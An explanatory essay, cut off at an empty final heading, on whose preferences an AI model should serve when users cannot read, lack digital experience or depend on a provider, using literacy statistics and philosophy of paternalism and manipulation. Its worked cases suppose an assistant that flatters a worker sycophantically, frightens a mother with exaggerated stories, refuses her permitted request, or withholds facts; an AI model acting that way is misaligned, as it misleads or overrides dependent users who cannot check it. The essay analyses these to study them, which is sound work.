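# Whose preferences count in AI alignment when users lack literacy or digital experience

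## Who are these users, and what makes their preferences hard to follow?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend and value. Developers of AI assistants, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language, usually start from the idea that the assistant should find out what the user wants and help with it. That works reasonably well for someone who knows roughly what the assistant can do and notices when an answer is wrong.

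Some users read little or nothing, and some have hardly used a phone except to make calls. Others read well and handle a phone well, but reach the assistant through an office that also controls their housing or income. Governments, charities and companies offer assistants to people in all these situations. The organisation that offers an assistant and sets its instructions is its provider. In these situations, a user's request may be a poor guide to what the user wants. The reply also depends on the preferences of the provider, any relative who holds the phone, and the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

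### How many people

UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, estimates that 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024. Two-thirds of them were women, and most lived in sub-Saharan Africa or in Central and Southern Asia, according to *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a note from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). UNDP, the UN's development agency, still cited the total in September 2026 in its article *The words that change lives*.

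The figure of 739 million rests on a very low bar for literacy. Montoya's *SDG 4.6.2*, written for UNESCO's statistics institute, defines a literate person as one who can read, write and understand a short, simple sentence about everyday life. Some countries test this, while others let people declare it themselves. The measure does not show whether someone can fill out a job application or read health instructions, as Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) points out. So 739 million is best read as a minimum, and the number of people who would struggle with a letter about their benefits must be a good deal higher.

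The measure is also of little use in rich countries, many of which have stopped tracking it closely because nearly everyone passes. For 2015 to 2024, Montoya shows adult literacy rates for only about one in six countries in Europe and Northern America. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used a harder test in its 2023 Survey of Adult Skills, which had people aged 16 to 65 work through real reading tasks. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* reports that on average 26% scored at or below Level 1, the two lowest of six bands, with a range from 10% in Japan to 53% in Chile. An adult at Level 1 can find a fact on a single page if the question points directly to it. The 9% of adults who scored below Level 1 take in meaning one sentence at a time. Long texts full of conditions, like most official eligibility rules, are typical of Level 4, which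 only about 12% of adults reach.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that about 2 billion people, roughly a quarter of humanity, are offline in 2026. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries (ITU, 2026). Lack of a signal explains little of this, since 97% of people live within reach of at least a 3G mobile network. Price probably explains more. In the least developed countries, a mobile data plan costs a median 6.1% of average national income per head, compared with 1.2% worldwide. In low-income countries, only 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone.

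These figures count use and ownership. The ITU counts a person who only ever opens one messaging app as online, though that person may not know how to use anything else online. None of the figures on reading or connection measures how much a person depends on whoever provides a service.

### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

Providers often treat "vulnerable users" as one group. Three invented cases show why that is a mistake.

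A retired history professor who buys her first smartphone at 78 can read very well and still have low digital literacy, meaning little skill or experience in using phones, apps and online services. She does not know which things on the screen are advertisements, how to get back to a page she has closed, or that an assistant can make up a book and cite it in fluent prose. She would benefit from practice and from someone showing her what to do, but shorter words would not help and might annoy her.

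A building worker might send forty voice messages a day and transfer money to his family by phone, yet be unable to read an accident report his employer hands him. He has low literacy but no trouble with the technology. Such a case is plausible. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* reports that adults at Level 1 or below in either reading or arithmetic, who make up 31% of those surveyed, typically struggle to fill out basic forms. Poor reading also doesn't imply a general lack of ability. *Do countries face different low skill challenges* shows that 20% of the adults the OECD classes as low-skilled read poorly but handle numbers at a medium level or better, although 64% are weak in both. The worker needs speech in place of text, and some way to find out what the report commits him to.

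The last case is an engineer seeking asylum. She reads the local language well and is good with her phone. A single reception office decides where she sleeps, what allowance she gets and when she has her interview, and the office's assistant is the only quick way to reach it. Her condition is low power, which means depending on a provider, an official or a relative, with no good alternative and little ability to complain or leave. Plain language and voice input would not help with this, but another way to reach the office or a complaints body outside it might.

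Statistics can hide people like her. In the 2023 survey, 1.7% of respondents could not take the full test, mostly because of language, and answered a short doorstep questionnaire instead. The OECD estimated their reading scores from their background, and almost all of the estimates were at the bottom of the scale. Yet the OECD reports that 31% of this group had a post-secondary qualification and 91% were born abroad. A newcomer with a degree who has not yet learned the language can therefore be recorded as having low skills. A provider relying on that record would simplify its messages when it should translate them.

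There is also some evidence that weak skills and a sense of powerlessness don't always occur together. In the same survey, 16% of low-skilled adults felt strongly able to influence politics, compared with 18% of those with medium skills, and in Israel and Poland the low-skilled group was more confident. This is weak evidence, because confidence about politics is only a rough proxy for dependence on an office, but it is a reason not to infer one condition from another.

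Many people have two of the conditions, or all three. A farmer who cannot read, has just borrowed a phone and relies on one extension officer for seed needs every remedy, because no one remedy replaces the others.

### How an assistant is built, and whose preferences go in

Several groups of people influence an AI system's answers before a user types or speaks a first question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages at which this happens.

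Developers first gather an immense amount of text and other material from the internet and filter it, for instance to remove duplicates and harmful content. During pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months and learns their patterns, which gives it broad knowledge of language and the world. The data reflects the preferences of people whose writing ends up online and of the staff who decide what to filter out. People who have never been online have contributed almost nothing directly. One result is that current systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data.

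A pre-trained model is not yet a very useful assistant, so developers refine it further. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this stage to teaching a student through practice and feedback. Part of it is preference training, known technically as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind that raters prefer. The raters' preferences shape the model, as do the developer's choice of raters and method for combining conflicting ratings. For mathematics and computer code, developers can also reward answers that a program has checked. No program can check whether an answer about housing left an applicant better off, so training on such questions relies on somebody's opinion.

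Developers also write rules for how the model should behave. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its rules as the Model Spec. When instructions conflict, the Model Spec's "chain of command" puts OpenAI's first, then the developer's, then the user's. "Developer" in this ranking means whoever builds a product on the model, which for a public service is usually the provider or its contractor. Users can change many of the default behaviours, but only within limits that OpenAI and the developer set.

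Finally, the provider adds standing instructions that users normally never see. These specify which topics to cover or refuse, what tone and language to use, and when to refer people to a human. The provider may also add filters. A ministry's assistant is often a general model from a large company with a page or two of these instructions added, so the ministry's preferences affect every conversation.

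This last step matters a great deal for a dependent user. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. It also promises never to use hidden instructions to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity, but only in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise doesn't cover an assistant that a reception office builds on the same model, and the engineer has no way of knowing what instructions the office wrote.

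### What "do what the user wants" takes for granted

The user's wishes come last and rank below the provider's, but most of what an assistant does in a conversation is respond to them. "Do what the user wants" is a sensible instruction as long as four conditions hold. The user knows the options, including what the assistant can do and what other help exists. The user can express a wish in a form the assistant can understand, can judge the answer well enough to reject a bad one, and can leave and get the same thing somewhere else.

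The ability to recognize bad answers and switch to another assistant also protects users the provider never hears from, because its usage will fall if it serves them badly. When users can do neither, heavy use of an assistant is not evidence that it serves them well.

| Assumption | Low literacy | Low digital literacy | Low power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the options | Fails for options that appear only in print | Fails: the user does not know what the assistant can do, or what else exists | Holds, but the options are few |
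| Can express a wish | Fails with typing, mostly holds with speech | Shaky: the user may not know how to rephrase or correct a request | Fails if honesty seems risky |
| Can judge the answer | Fails when the only check is a written document | Holds for familiar subjects, fails for errors peculiar to AI | Holds |
| Can leave | Holds if help is available in person or by phone | Holds if the user knows another route | Fails |

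Speech lets the building worker photograph the accident report, ask about it aloud and listen to the reply, but he cannot check the reply against the report because he cannot read it. The professor, by contrast, would catch a bad argument about the Thirty Years' War at once, but fifty years of scholarship have not taught her that a confident, well-written paragraph may have no source behind it.

The engineer can phrase any question perfectly, but if she suspects that the office reads the conversations, she may ask about visiting hours when she wants to report mould in her room. An assistant that relies only on what she asks will serve a preference she does not much care about. Better questions from the assistant would not fix this, because it is reasonable for her to keep quiet if she thinks the office might be reading.

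Even before a person uses an assistant, not knowing the options can also affect what they want. UNDP describes Bora Lwahisa, a trader in eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo who knew how to sell but could not tell her capital from her earnings. After two months of lessons in reading, writing and arithmetic, she understood that she had been trading at a loss. If, before the lessons, she had asked an assistant to help her sell more, it could have done so, and she might have thanked it. Philosophers disagree about whether her real preference was the one she held then or the one she would have formed if she had known she was losing money.

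An assistant can fail users like these in several ways. Suppose the building worker asks for help completing his report in whatever way gets him paid soonest, and the fastest option gives up his right to claim for later treatment. Deference is doing what the user asks, or accepting the user's judgment, without contesting it, as when the assistant picks the fast option. Paternalism is limiting or overriding a person's choice for that person's own good, as when the assistant refuses to complete the report that way. Manipulation is influencing a person by bypassing their reasoning or exploiting weaknesses in it, for example by playing on his fear of an injury that almost never follows such accidents. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A sycophantic assistant would assure him that the fast option is a smart choice,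 which he cannot check.

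## What does a person prefer when they do not know the options?

Suppose a widow in her late sixties cannot read and lives with her son and his family. The state owes her a pension, but the account is in her son's name and he collects the money each month. The pensions ministry's phone assistant asks whether she would like the pension in her own name, and she says she doesn't need that, because her son collects it.

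Her answer could mean at least three things. She may know that she could have the money herself and prefer things as they are, since the pay office is far away and her son is honest. She may have turned the money down without knowing that the pension is hers. Or she may know the pension is hers and still not want it, because after forty years of other people handling the money she no longer thinks of it as something a woman like her would have. An assistant that does what the user wants should leave the account alone in the first case, but what it should do in the other two depends on what "wants" means.

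### What an assistant could serve

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things an AI system could be aligned with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. Which one an assistant follows makes no difference for many requests, but it matters for the widow's.

Her instruction is to leave the account alone. Gabriel worries that a machine may follow instructions too literally, as when King Midas got exactly the golden touch he had asked for. Her broader intention is presumably to keep the money coming without trouble. An assistant that served that intention would warn her if her son's authorisation was about to expire, though she never asked about that. But if her intention rests on a mistake, such as thinking the pension is her son's by right, understanding it perfectly won't correct the mistake.

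Her revealed preferences are the ones her behaviour shows, and for years she has let her son go to the pay office. Gabriel points out that many different sets of wants could explain the same behaviour, and that behaviour gives evidence only about choices people really face. If nobody ever offered her an account, her years without one are no evidence about whether she would like one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says developers' existing efforts rely heavily on what users' choices or clicks suggest they want, and warns that such preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive.

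Her interests are what is good for her whatever she wants, such as health, shelter, security and some control over her own life. Gabriel notes that most people accept the core of this list, which makes interests an easier target than a theory of what it is rational to want. An assistant serving her interests would probably press her to take the account, because having her own money would protect her if her son died or they fell out. But the assistant does not know whether her son would resent losing the money. If he would, and she depends on him for a bed and for lifts to the clinic, the account could leave her worse off.

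Values are harder to define. Gabriel says an AI system aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) finds this description too vague to put into practice, and defines values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely means to something else. Preferences, by contrast, depend on a person's current understanding of the options. By this definition, the widow could keep the same value, such as not being a burden to her family, and still change her mind about the account when she learns that it would save her son a trip each month.

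Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people in general construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may not have a complete ranking of the options. The widow may have had no preference about the account until the phone rang, and formed one to answer the question. Different wording might have produced a different answer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that if interaction helps to form preferences, a developer who only checks whether users got what they asked for cannot distinguish an assistant that respected the widow from one that talked her into wanting what it had to offer.

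### The preference she would have if she knew

The economist John Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the only ultimate standard of what is good for that person, and he tried to correct for ignorance without giving anyone else authority over that good. He distinguished manifest preferences from true preferences in a passage that Nussbaum quotes in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Manifest preferences are the ones a person's behaviour shows, including those based on mistakes. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew every relevant fact, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a frame of mind that favours choosing well. If the widow says no only because she thinks the pension belongs to her son, her manifest preference is against the account, but her true preference may be for it.

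Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces how philosophers arrived at a more careful version. The simplest theory, that something is good for a person if and only if she desires it, fails when someone wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. A better test is what she would desire if she knew all about the thing and its consequences. She would also need to know the alternatives, be able to understand what she learned, have experienced the various lives open to her, and reason properly from ends to means. But a person who met all these conditions would not be much like the real one. In Shemmer's example, an uneducated labourer's informed self has learned the joy of proving theorems, and that self's desire to tackle a hard problem has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well.

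In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton proposed a way round this, in which the informed self acts as an adviser. Put as a definition:

> Something is good for a person if and only if her fully informed self, contemplating her actual situation, would want her to want it.

The fully informed widow can read and might enjoy keeping accounts. Railton asks what she would want for the real widow, who cannot read and finds the journey to the pay office hard. His version also deals with a problem that *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (Muehlhauser and Williamson, 2013) illustrates with a trip to the cinema. Someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up the times, but her fully informed self has no desire to, because she already knows them. Similarly, the informed widow has no reason to ask what the pension is worth, but she would advise the real widow to ask.

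### Problems with the imagined adviser

There may be more than one adviser. If the widow had been fully informed at 45, while her husband was alive, she might have wanted everything in the family's name. At 68 she might want her own account, and at 80 she might want someone to take money matters off her hands. Muehlhauser and Williamson discuss this as the "too many voices" objection, which they take from the philosopher David Sobel. Picking one moment looks arbitrary, and combining several requires a rule for settling disagreements between them. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest simulating many versions of the person and letting these vote and trade with one another. They had in mind a far more powerful machine than a ministry's phone assistant, which could not run such a simulation. Sobel (1994) concluded in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole full-information approach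 was unworkable.

Full information could also turn the adviser into someone else. The philosopher Connie Rosati pressed this point, and Norlin (1995) illustrates it in a review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. A person can compare liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming a different person. But to compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness, she would have to appreciate both from the inside, and each takes a different sort of character. An adviser who could take on both characters would have no personality left with which to prefer either life. The widow's options are less extreme, but there is still a real difference between running her own affairs and living in a household where nobody keeps track of whose money is whose.

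Rosati also argued that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and that an adviser with other sensibilities may care about other things. Shemmer describes an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. He wants his actual self, who has no good reason to convert, to do so too. Shemmer therefore requires that the adviser be able to justify the advice, if not to the actual person, then at least to somebody she has good reason to trust. Telling the widow that "a version of you that knew everything would want this" does not meet that condition, because neither she nor anyone she trusts could examine the reasons.

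Norlin offers a partial answer to Rosati, whose arguments target theories in which the person knows everything about her options. Those arguments might not apply to a more modest theory, in which she knows as much as she is capable of knowing. For a pension, I could say what that knowledge includes without using a philosopher's ideal.

She could learn the few relevant facts without becoming a different person: the money is hers, it comes to a certain sum each month, and she could hold the account and still let her son collect it.

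A harder problem is that somebody else has to imagine what the person would prefer. Nussbaum questions Harsanyi's appeal to the "state of mind most conducive to rational choice". A woman who fears her husband is presumably not in that state, and neither is one who has grown used to thinking that unequal control of money is a woman's lot. But saying so assumes that fear and low self-worth distort judgment, which is a view about value that goes beyond information and logic. Nussbaum makes the same point with videos that members of SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, made for one another. Women who watched them gained the confidence to try new things. People may say that these videos brought out what the women truly wanted, but nobody would say the same of videos that taught them to stay indoors all day.

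An official who thinks every woman should have her own money will imagine that an informed widow would want the account, while one who values family unity will imagine that she would turn it down. A language model's guess would draw mostly on text by people who live quite differently from her. Nobody can check these guesses, because the informed widow is imaginary.

### When the wish has adjusted to the circumstances

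The widow could know every fact about the pension and still feel that it is not for her. Gabriel cites David Hume's view that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any goal, including a harmful one.

An adaptive preference is one shaped by having had few or bad options. In "Sour Grapes", the social theorist Jon Elster uses the example of the fox who wants some grapes, finds he cannot reach them and decides they are sour. According to Nussbaum, Elster distrusts this change because it happens without the person's control or awareness. He contrasts adaptive preferences with those that people have reflected on and endorsed.

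Nussbaum thinks Elster's model faults too many preferences. Children who want to fly like birds give up the idea, and short adults stop hoping to play professional basketball, and they are probably better off for it. The model also leaves out people who never wanted what they lack. If the widow grew up in a village where no woman had an account, she never had a desire for one that she could give up.

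Some of the economist Amartya Sen's examples involve lifelong habit. The best known, which Nussbaum reports, comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine. In the survey, 45.6% of widowers rated their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of widows, though widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. Sen concluded that quiet acceptance of deprivation makes satisfaction a poor measure of how people are doing. The survey does not prove that the widows felt well, since some may have seen no point in complaining to a surveyor or thought it unwise.

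Nussbaum's own evidence comes from conversations in India. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh she met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they had apparently not thought of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government for clean water and electricity, and they were glad of the change. Nussbaum distinguishes two steps, recognising that one's situation is bad and recognising that one has a right to something better. A woman named Vasanti had long known that her husband's violence was bad, but only later thought of it as a violation of her rights. If the widow's preference is adaptive, a phone call telling her the monthly sum may not lead her to recognise either.

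Nussbaum argues that a state should guarantee its citizens certain capabilities, whether or not they use them. She rejects both the view that all existing preferences count equally and the view that they don't count at all. Applied to the pension, her argument implies that the ministry must make an account in the widow's name a real possibility, even if few widows ask for one, but not that the ministry should overrule this widow if she doesn't want one.

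### Khader's reply

The philosopher Serene Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, warns against treating the choices of deprived people as less truly their own. Her example is a teenage girl who accepts the husband her parents propose because marriage offers some security and there are no decent jobs for girls who finish school. The girl may dream of a career and still judge, correctly, that she would lose too much by refusing. Outsiders who attribute her choice to low aspirations will try to raise them, but she will still have no decent job to take. Khader describes programmes that did harm this way, for instance by denying small loans to girls who had left school.

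The widow may have struck a similar bargain. She gets a room, meals and care when she is ill, and the household gets her pension. Asking for it back could look like an accusation. If so, she has made a reasonable choice among poor options, not an ignorant one, and her sense of her own worth may be sound.

Khader still thinks that adaptive preferences exist and that institutions should sometimes try to change them. A review of her 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her definition. An adaptive preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, was formed in conditions that don't support flourishing, and is one the person might be persuaded to change after scrutinising it and experiencing better conditions. She also describes three mistakes that outsiders make, and a ministry could make all of them with the widow. It could take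 her answer for what she wants most, when she is making the best of a bad situation. It could miss that she has traded control of the money for physical security. Or it could mistake families pooling their income, an unfamiliar way of living well, for deprivation.

Khader proposes deliberating with people. The outsider starts with an intentionally vague and minimal idea of what a good life needs, and the two sides work out together what it means in this person's circumstances and what should change. The reviewer asks why the girl's preference should be called adaptive if the only problem is with her options. The reviewer also objects that Khader seems to argue that such preferences must be autonomous because treating them otherwise would have bad results, which does not follow. Finally, Khader admits that people who do not want to flourish are difficult cases for her theory. The first two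 objections matter less for an assistant than for a philosopher, because an assistant needs to know how to treat the widow's answer and can do that without a theory of autonomy. The last objection still applies, and talking will not always settle the matter.

### Telling the readings apart

The readings lead to different predictions about what the widow would say or do next. Khader's bargain needs its own column because it calls for a different response from a choice the widow is happy with.

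| Test | Contented choice | Ignorance | Adaptation | Bargain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whose money it is | Says it is hers | Says it is her son's, or doesn't know | May know, but finds the question odd | Says it is hers, perhaps reluctantly |
| Explain the entitlement and ask again | Still no, with practical reasons | Often changes her answer | Still no: "that's not for me" | Still no, for fear of trouble at home |
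| Ask when her son is not there | Same answer | Same answer until someone explains | Same answer | Answer may change |
| Offer an account from which her son can still collect | Doesn't much mind | Interested once she understands | Little interest | May well accept |
| Let her spend time with widows who have their own accounts | Little change | Learns from them | May begin to want one | Little change unless she becomes less dependent |

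Explaining the entitlement is the easiest of these tests, and it best distinguishes ignorance from the other explanations. A private conversation is the best way to detect a bargain. Nussbaum cites research from South Asia and Malaysia to argue that women living under oppression often say something quite different to people they trust, or reveal it through what they do in secret. An assistant on the son's phone is poorly placed to hear it.

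Adaptation is the hardest explanation to establish, because a contented widow and a resigned one may give the same answers for months. Outsiders can also easily assume it. Lay people surveyed for the paper *Adaptive Preferences* often attributed adaptive attitudes when they considered a woman who endures domestic violence. More than one explanation can also apply, as when the widow doesn't know the size of the pension and is afraid to ask.

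### What the assistant can do without knowing her

The assistant can accept her first answer without knowing anything about her, but that treats her ignorance as a choice. Serving her interests requires knowing how her son would react. To serve her fully informed preference, the assistant would have to simulate what she would want if she understood the options, without ever having met her. To tell whether she has adapted her preferences to her circumstances, it would need something like her life history.

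Informing the real widow and asking her again requires much less. The assistant needs to know the pension rules, which the ministry can supply, and it can let her weigh her family life herself. This is close to Norlin's modest version of the informed-preference view, except that nobody has to guess what she would say. It also meets Shemmer's condition, because she hears the reasons and can discuss them with someone she trusts. And it fits the proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that a general assistant should follow the standards that the people affected would agree on for a good assistant, rather than simply try to satisfy preferences. A good pensions clerk would tell her that the money is hers, check that she had understood, and accept her answer.

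The assistant still needs a rough idea of her interests to choose which facts to mention. Security in old age and some control over money are enough for that, and few people would dispute that she has those interests. The assistant should also mention the account her son could still collect from, since that might suit her if she is worried about a quarrel.

If her preference is adaptive, this approach will probably leave it unchanged, at least at first. That is a real harm, but usually a smaller one than moving the account against her wishes, which could make her lose her place in the household. If the offer stays open, she can change a "no" next month. If the entitlement lapses after a deadline, waiting is no longer safe, and the assistant should tell her the date and offer her a private conversation with a person.

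## How do deference, paternalism and manipulation differ for these users?

A clerk who informs the widow and then accepts her answer does more than obey her, but does not overrule her. The difference matters more when someone else stands to gain from a user's mistake.

Suppose a mother asks a benefits assistant to draft a message to an agent, agreeing to pay him about two days' wages to file her child-benefit claim. The form is free to file, and her request doesn't show whether she knows that. The assistant could write the message or refuse. It could tell her alarming stories about agents until she drops the idea. Or it could tell her that filing is free and then do what she decides.

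Most people would choose the last of these. Their reasons also help settle what the assistant should do if she cannot read the reply, or if the agent is her landlord.

### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if the harm is possible and not certain, Mill thinks only the person himself can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Others should warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, or too delirious, excited or absorbed to think clearly.

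Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses a man who is about to cross a dangerous bridge and speaks only Japanese, so nobody there can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him just long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist would let him. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. Nothing is wrong with the man's judgment, but he hasn't received a warning he can understand. A mother who cannot read is in the same position when an assistant warns her in text.

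Dworkin credits the term "soft paternalism" to the philosopher Joel Feinberg. In Feinberg's view, when a person's choice is not fully voluntary, others may give information or point out a flaw in the reasoning, but they must respect the voluntary choice that follows. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning AI models with a written specification, includes a similar principle that an assistant should make clear any risks the person may not have considered and then respect the person's choice.

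Dworkin defines an act or omission as paternalistic if it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, happens without that person's consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will serve that person's welfare, interests or values. In his account, interference includes withholding information that a person has a right to have. So an assistant that drafts the mother's message but doesn't mention free filing, to avoid confusing her, is being paternalistic even though it looks obedient.

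Refusal is harder to classify. Dworkin describes a father who does not trust one child with money and leaves that child's share to a sibling to manage. Dworkin doubts that this interferes with the child's liberty, since the child had no legal claim to the inheritance. By similar reasoning, a mother who writes easily loses little if the assistant refuses, because she can write the message herself. But when a mother cannot write and has nobody else to ask, a refusal comes close to making the decision for her.

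Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2012) goes further than Feinberg and defends coercive paternalism. She argues that people routinely choose bad means to their own ends and that information often fails to correct them, so the state may compel them when a law would serve goals they already have and would do more good than harm. This might support a rule against charging for free forms, but it gives the assistant a weaker reason to refuse. Lawmakers can study thousands of claims and find out whether agents' clients end up worse off. The assistant has one request from one mother, and doesn't know whether this agent also waits in line for her or knows which documents the office tends to reject.

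### Why help can be insulting

Other philosophers think paternalism is wrong mainly because it rests on a low opinion of the other person. According to Seana Shiffrin, a person acts paternalistically when they substitute their own judgment or agency for someone else's, on a matter that is properly the other person's, because they regard their own as better. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism*, quotes her remark that this delivers "a special sort of insult to competent, autonomous agents". Jonathan Quong holds that paternalism treats an adult as if she were unable, at least for the moment, to pursue her own good rationally, which in his view diminishes her moral status as a free and equal citizen.

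The low opinion may be correct, though. If the mother doesn't know that the form is free, it is hard to see what is wrong with believing that she doesn't and acting on it. Turner (2024) makes this objection in *Paternalism at a Distance* and also finds it in Conly. He adds that equal moral status never depended on people being equally good at making decisions. Paternalism can instead damage a person's social status, meaning how others see her and how she comes to see herself, and he expects more of this damage where inequality is already wide.

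Cornell replies that a true remark can still be an insult, as when a stranger tells someone that he dresses badly. He thinks the insult lies in what an action expresses, whatever the motive, and that even giving information can be insulting. His example is politely telling everyone in line at McDonald's the nutritional facts about their diets.

Telling the mother that filing is free is much less intrusive than that, because she has come to a benefits service about one of its own forms. But it matters who else the assistant tells. Turner argues that general rules stigmatise people less than interventions aimed at individuals. The assistant can avoid singling out people who spell badly by mentioning free filing to everyone who brings up an agent.

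The frequency of interventions matters too. Cornell compares two husbands whose wives overwork. One intervenes forcefully, but only once. The other never forces anything, but he hides his wife's phone, gets their daughter to call and say she misses her, and "forgets" to pass on work messages. Cornell finds the second husband worse because his constant small interventions imply that his wife cannot run her own life. An assistant that queried every request from an inexperienced user would be like the second husband, however polite each query was.

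### Two accounts of manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence another person's decisions. They consider an influence covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Their longer paper, *Online Manipulation* (2019), opens with a report that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". A teenager can see such an advertisement without knowing why it appeared at that moment.

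People differ in what they could easily become aware of. If an agent has paid to appear at the top of a search for help with benefits, a regular internet user will probably recognise the advertisement. The retired professor with her first smartphone may think the search engine is recommending him. On this definition, the same listing could manipulate her but not the regular user, which seems right. This gives providers a reason to test for hidden influence with inexperienced people.

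The definition does not fit a guilt trip. The agent may say to the mother, "After all I did for your brother, you'd go behind my back?" She knows exactly what he is doing, and it may work anyway. Most people would call that manipulation, as *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out in discussing guilt trips and nagging.

The account in *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) does cover guilt trips. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards they should meet, and manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. The agent manipulates the mother by trying to make her feel more guilt than she has reason to feel. An assistant that told her about agents who ran off with people's papers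 would also be manipulating her if the stories made a rare event feel likely, even if they were all true.

Emotional blackmail is a counterexample to the view that manipulation works through faulty beliefs or emotions. Suppose the agent is the mother's brother-in-law, and he threatens to stop speaking to her if she files the form herself. She would also lose her lifts to the clinic. She is right to believe him, and her worry is in proportion to what she would lose, so neither her beliefs nor her emotions are faulty. In a 2025 book, Noggle extends his account to pressure by arguing that it works through a different mistake, acting against one's own better judgment. That describes a parent who gives in to a nagging teenager, but it doesn't obviously describe the mother, because paying her brother-in-law may be her best choice.

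An older account of manipulation, by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, suits dependent users better. They describe a patient who takes a drug only because the doctor would be upset otherwise. They count this as manipulation, since the pressure is awkward to resist but falls short of coercion. Their account doesn't require the patient to have made a mistake.

Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, which makes it unclear whether a machine can manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation cites Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. A developer could meet that condition by rewarding an assistant for keeping users away from agents without checking what it tells those users.

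### Whose judgment decides, and how the influence works

The assistant's possible responses differ in whose judgment about what is good for the mother decides what happens, and in whether any influence on her works through her own reasoning.

| Response | Whose judgment decides? | Does the influence pass through her reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the message (deference) | Hers, or the agent's if he has misled her | The assistant exerts none |
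| Refuse (paternalism) | The assistant's | No: she may think as before, but she loses the help |
| Frighten her (manipulation) | The assistant's, though she appears to decide | Only in a distorted form |
| Tell her filing is free, then follow her decision | Hers | Yes |

Paternalism and manipulation can overlap, because paternalism depends on why someone interferes and manipulation on how. Frightening the mother for her own good is both, while an open refusal for the same reason is only paternalistic. The agent's guilt trip is manipulative but not paternalistic, because he does it for his own profit.

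Frightening the mother is objectionable even if the intentions are good. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation describes Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may be right to do so, but it would still have been better to find another way. The mother's case is easier because she can simply be told that the form is free. Frightening her would also leave her with an exaggerated fear of agents, and she might need one if she ever has to appeal.

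Any wording will influence her a little. Patients are more likely to accept an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% death rate. Some defenders of gentle steering argue that deliberate influence isn't manipulative, because some influence is unavoidable. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a packed train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival for a job out of the door. The assistant can at least give both sides: "You can file this yourself for free. The agent's fee would pay for him to fill out the form and take it to the office."

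Deference has a different weakness, because the user's request may itself be the result of manipulation. The agent may have told the mother that everyone has to pay, and even what to ask the assistant for. If so, an assistant that simply drafts the message she asks for is carrying out his plan, and it probably writes a clearer acceptance than she would have. It hasn't misled her, but it has made it easier for someone else to profit from misleading her.

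Even so, paying an agent is not in itself evidence of a mistake. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe asks whether a person is mistaken by her own standards or only by someone else's. If the mother wants to save money for food and thinks the fee is compulsory, paying it is a mistake by her own standards. If she would rather pay than lose a morning at the office, paying is a mistake only by someone else's view of what her morning is worth. If she thinks official forms are not for people like her, her standard may itself be an adaptive preference. The writer Sarah Skwire made a related criticism of two economists who, in her view, inferred from people's poor choices that sellers had manipulated them. She saw this as contempt for the decisions of people poorer than the economists.

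### The same request from different users

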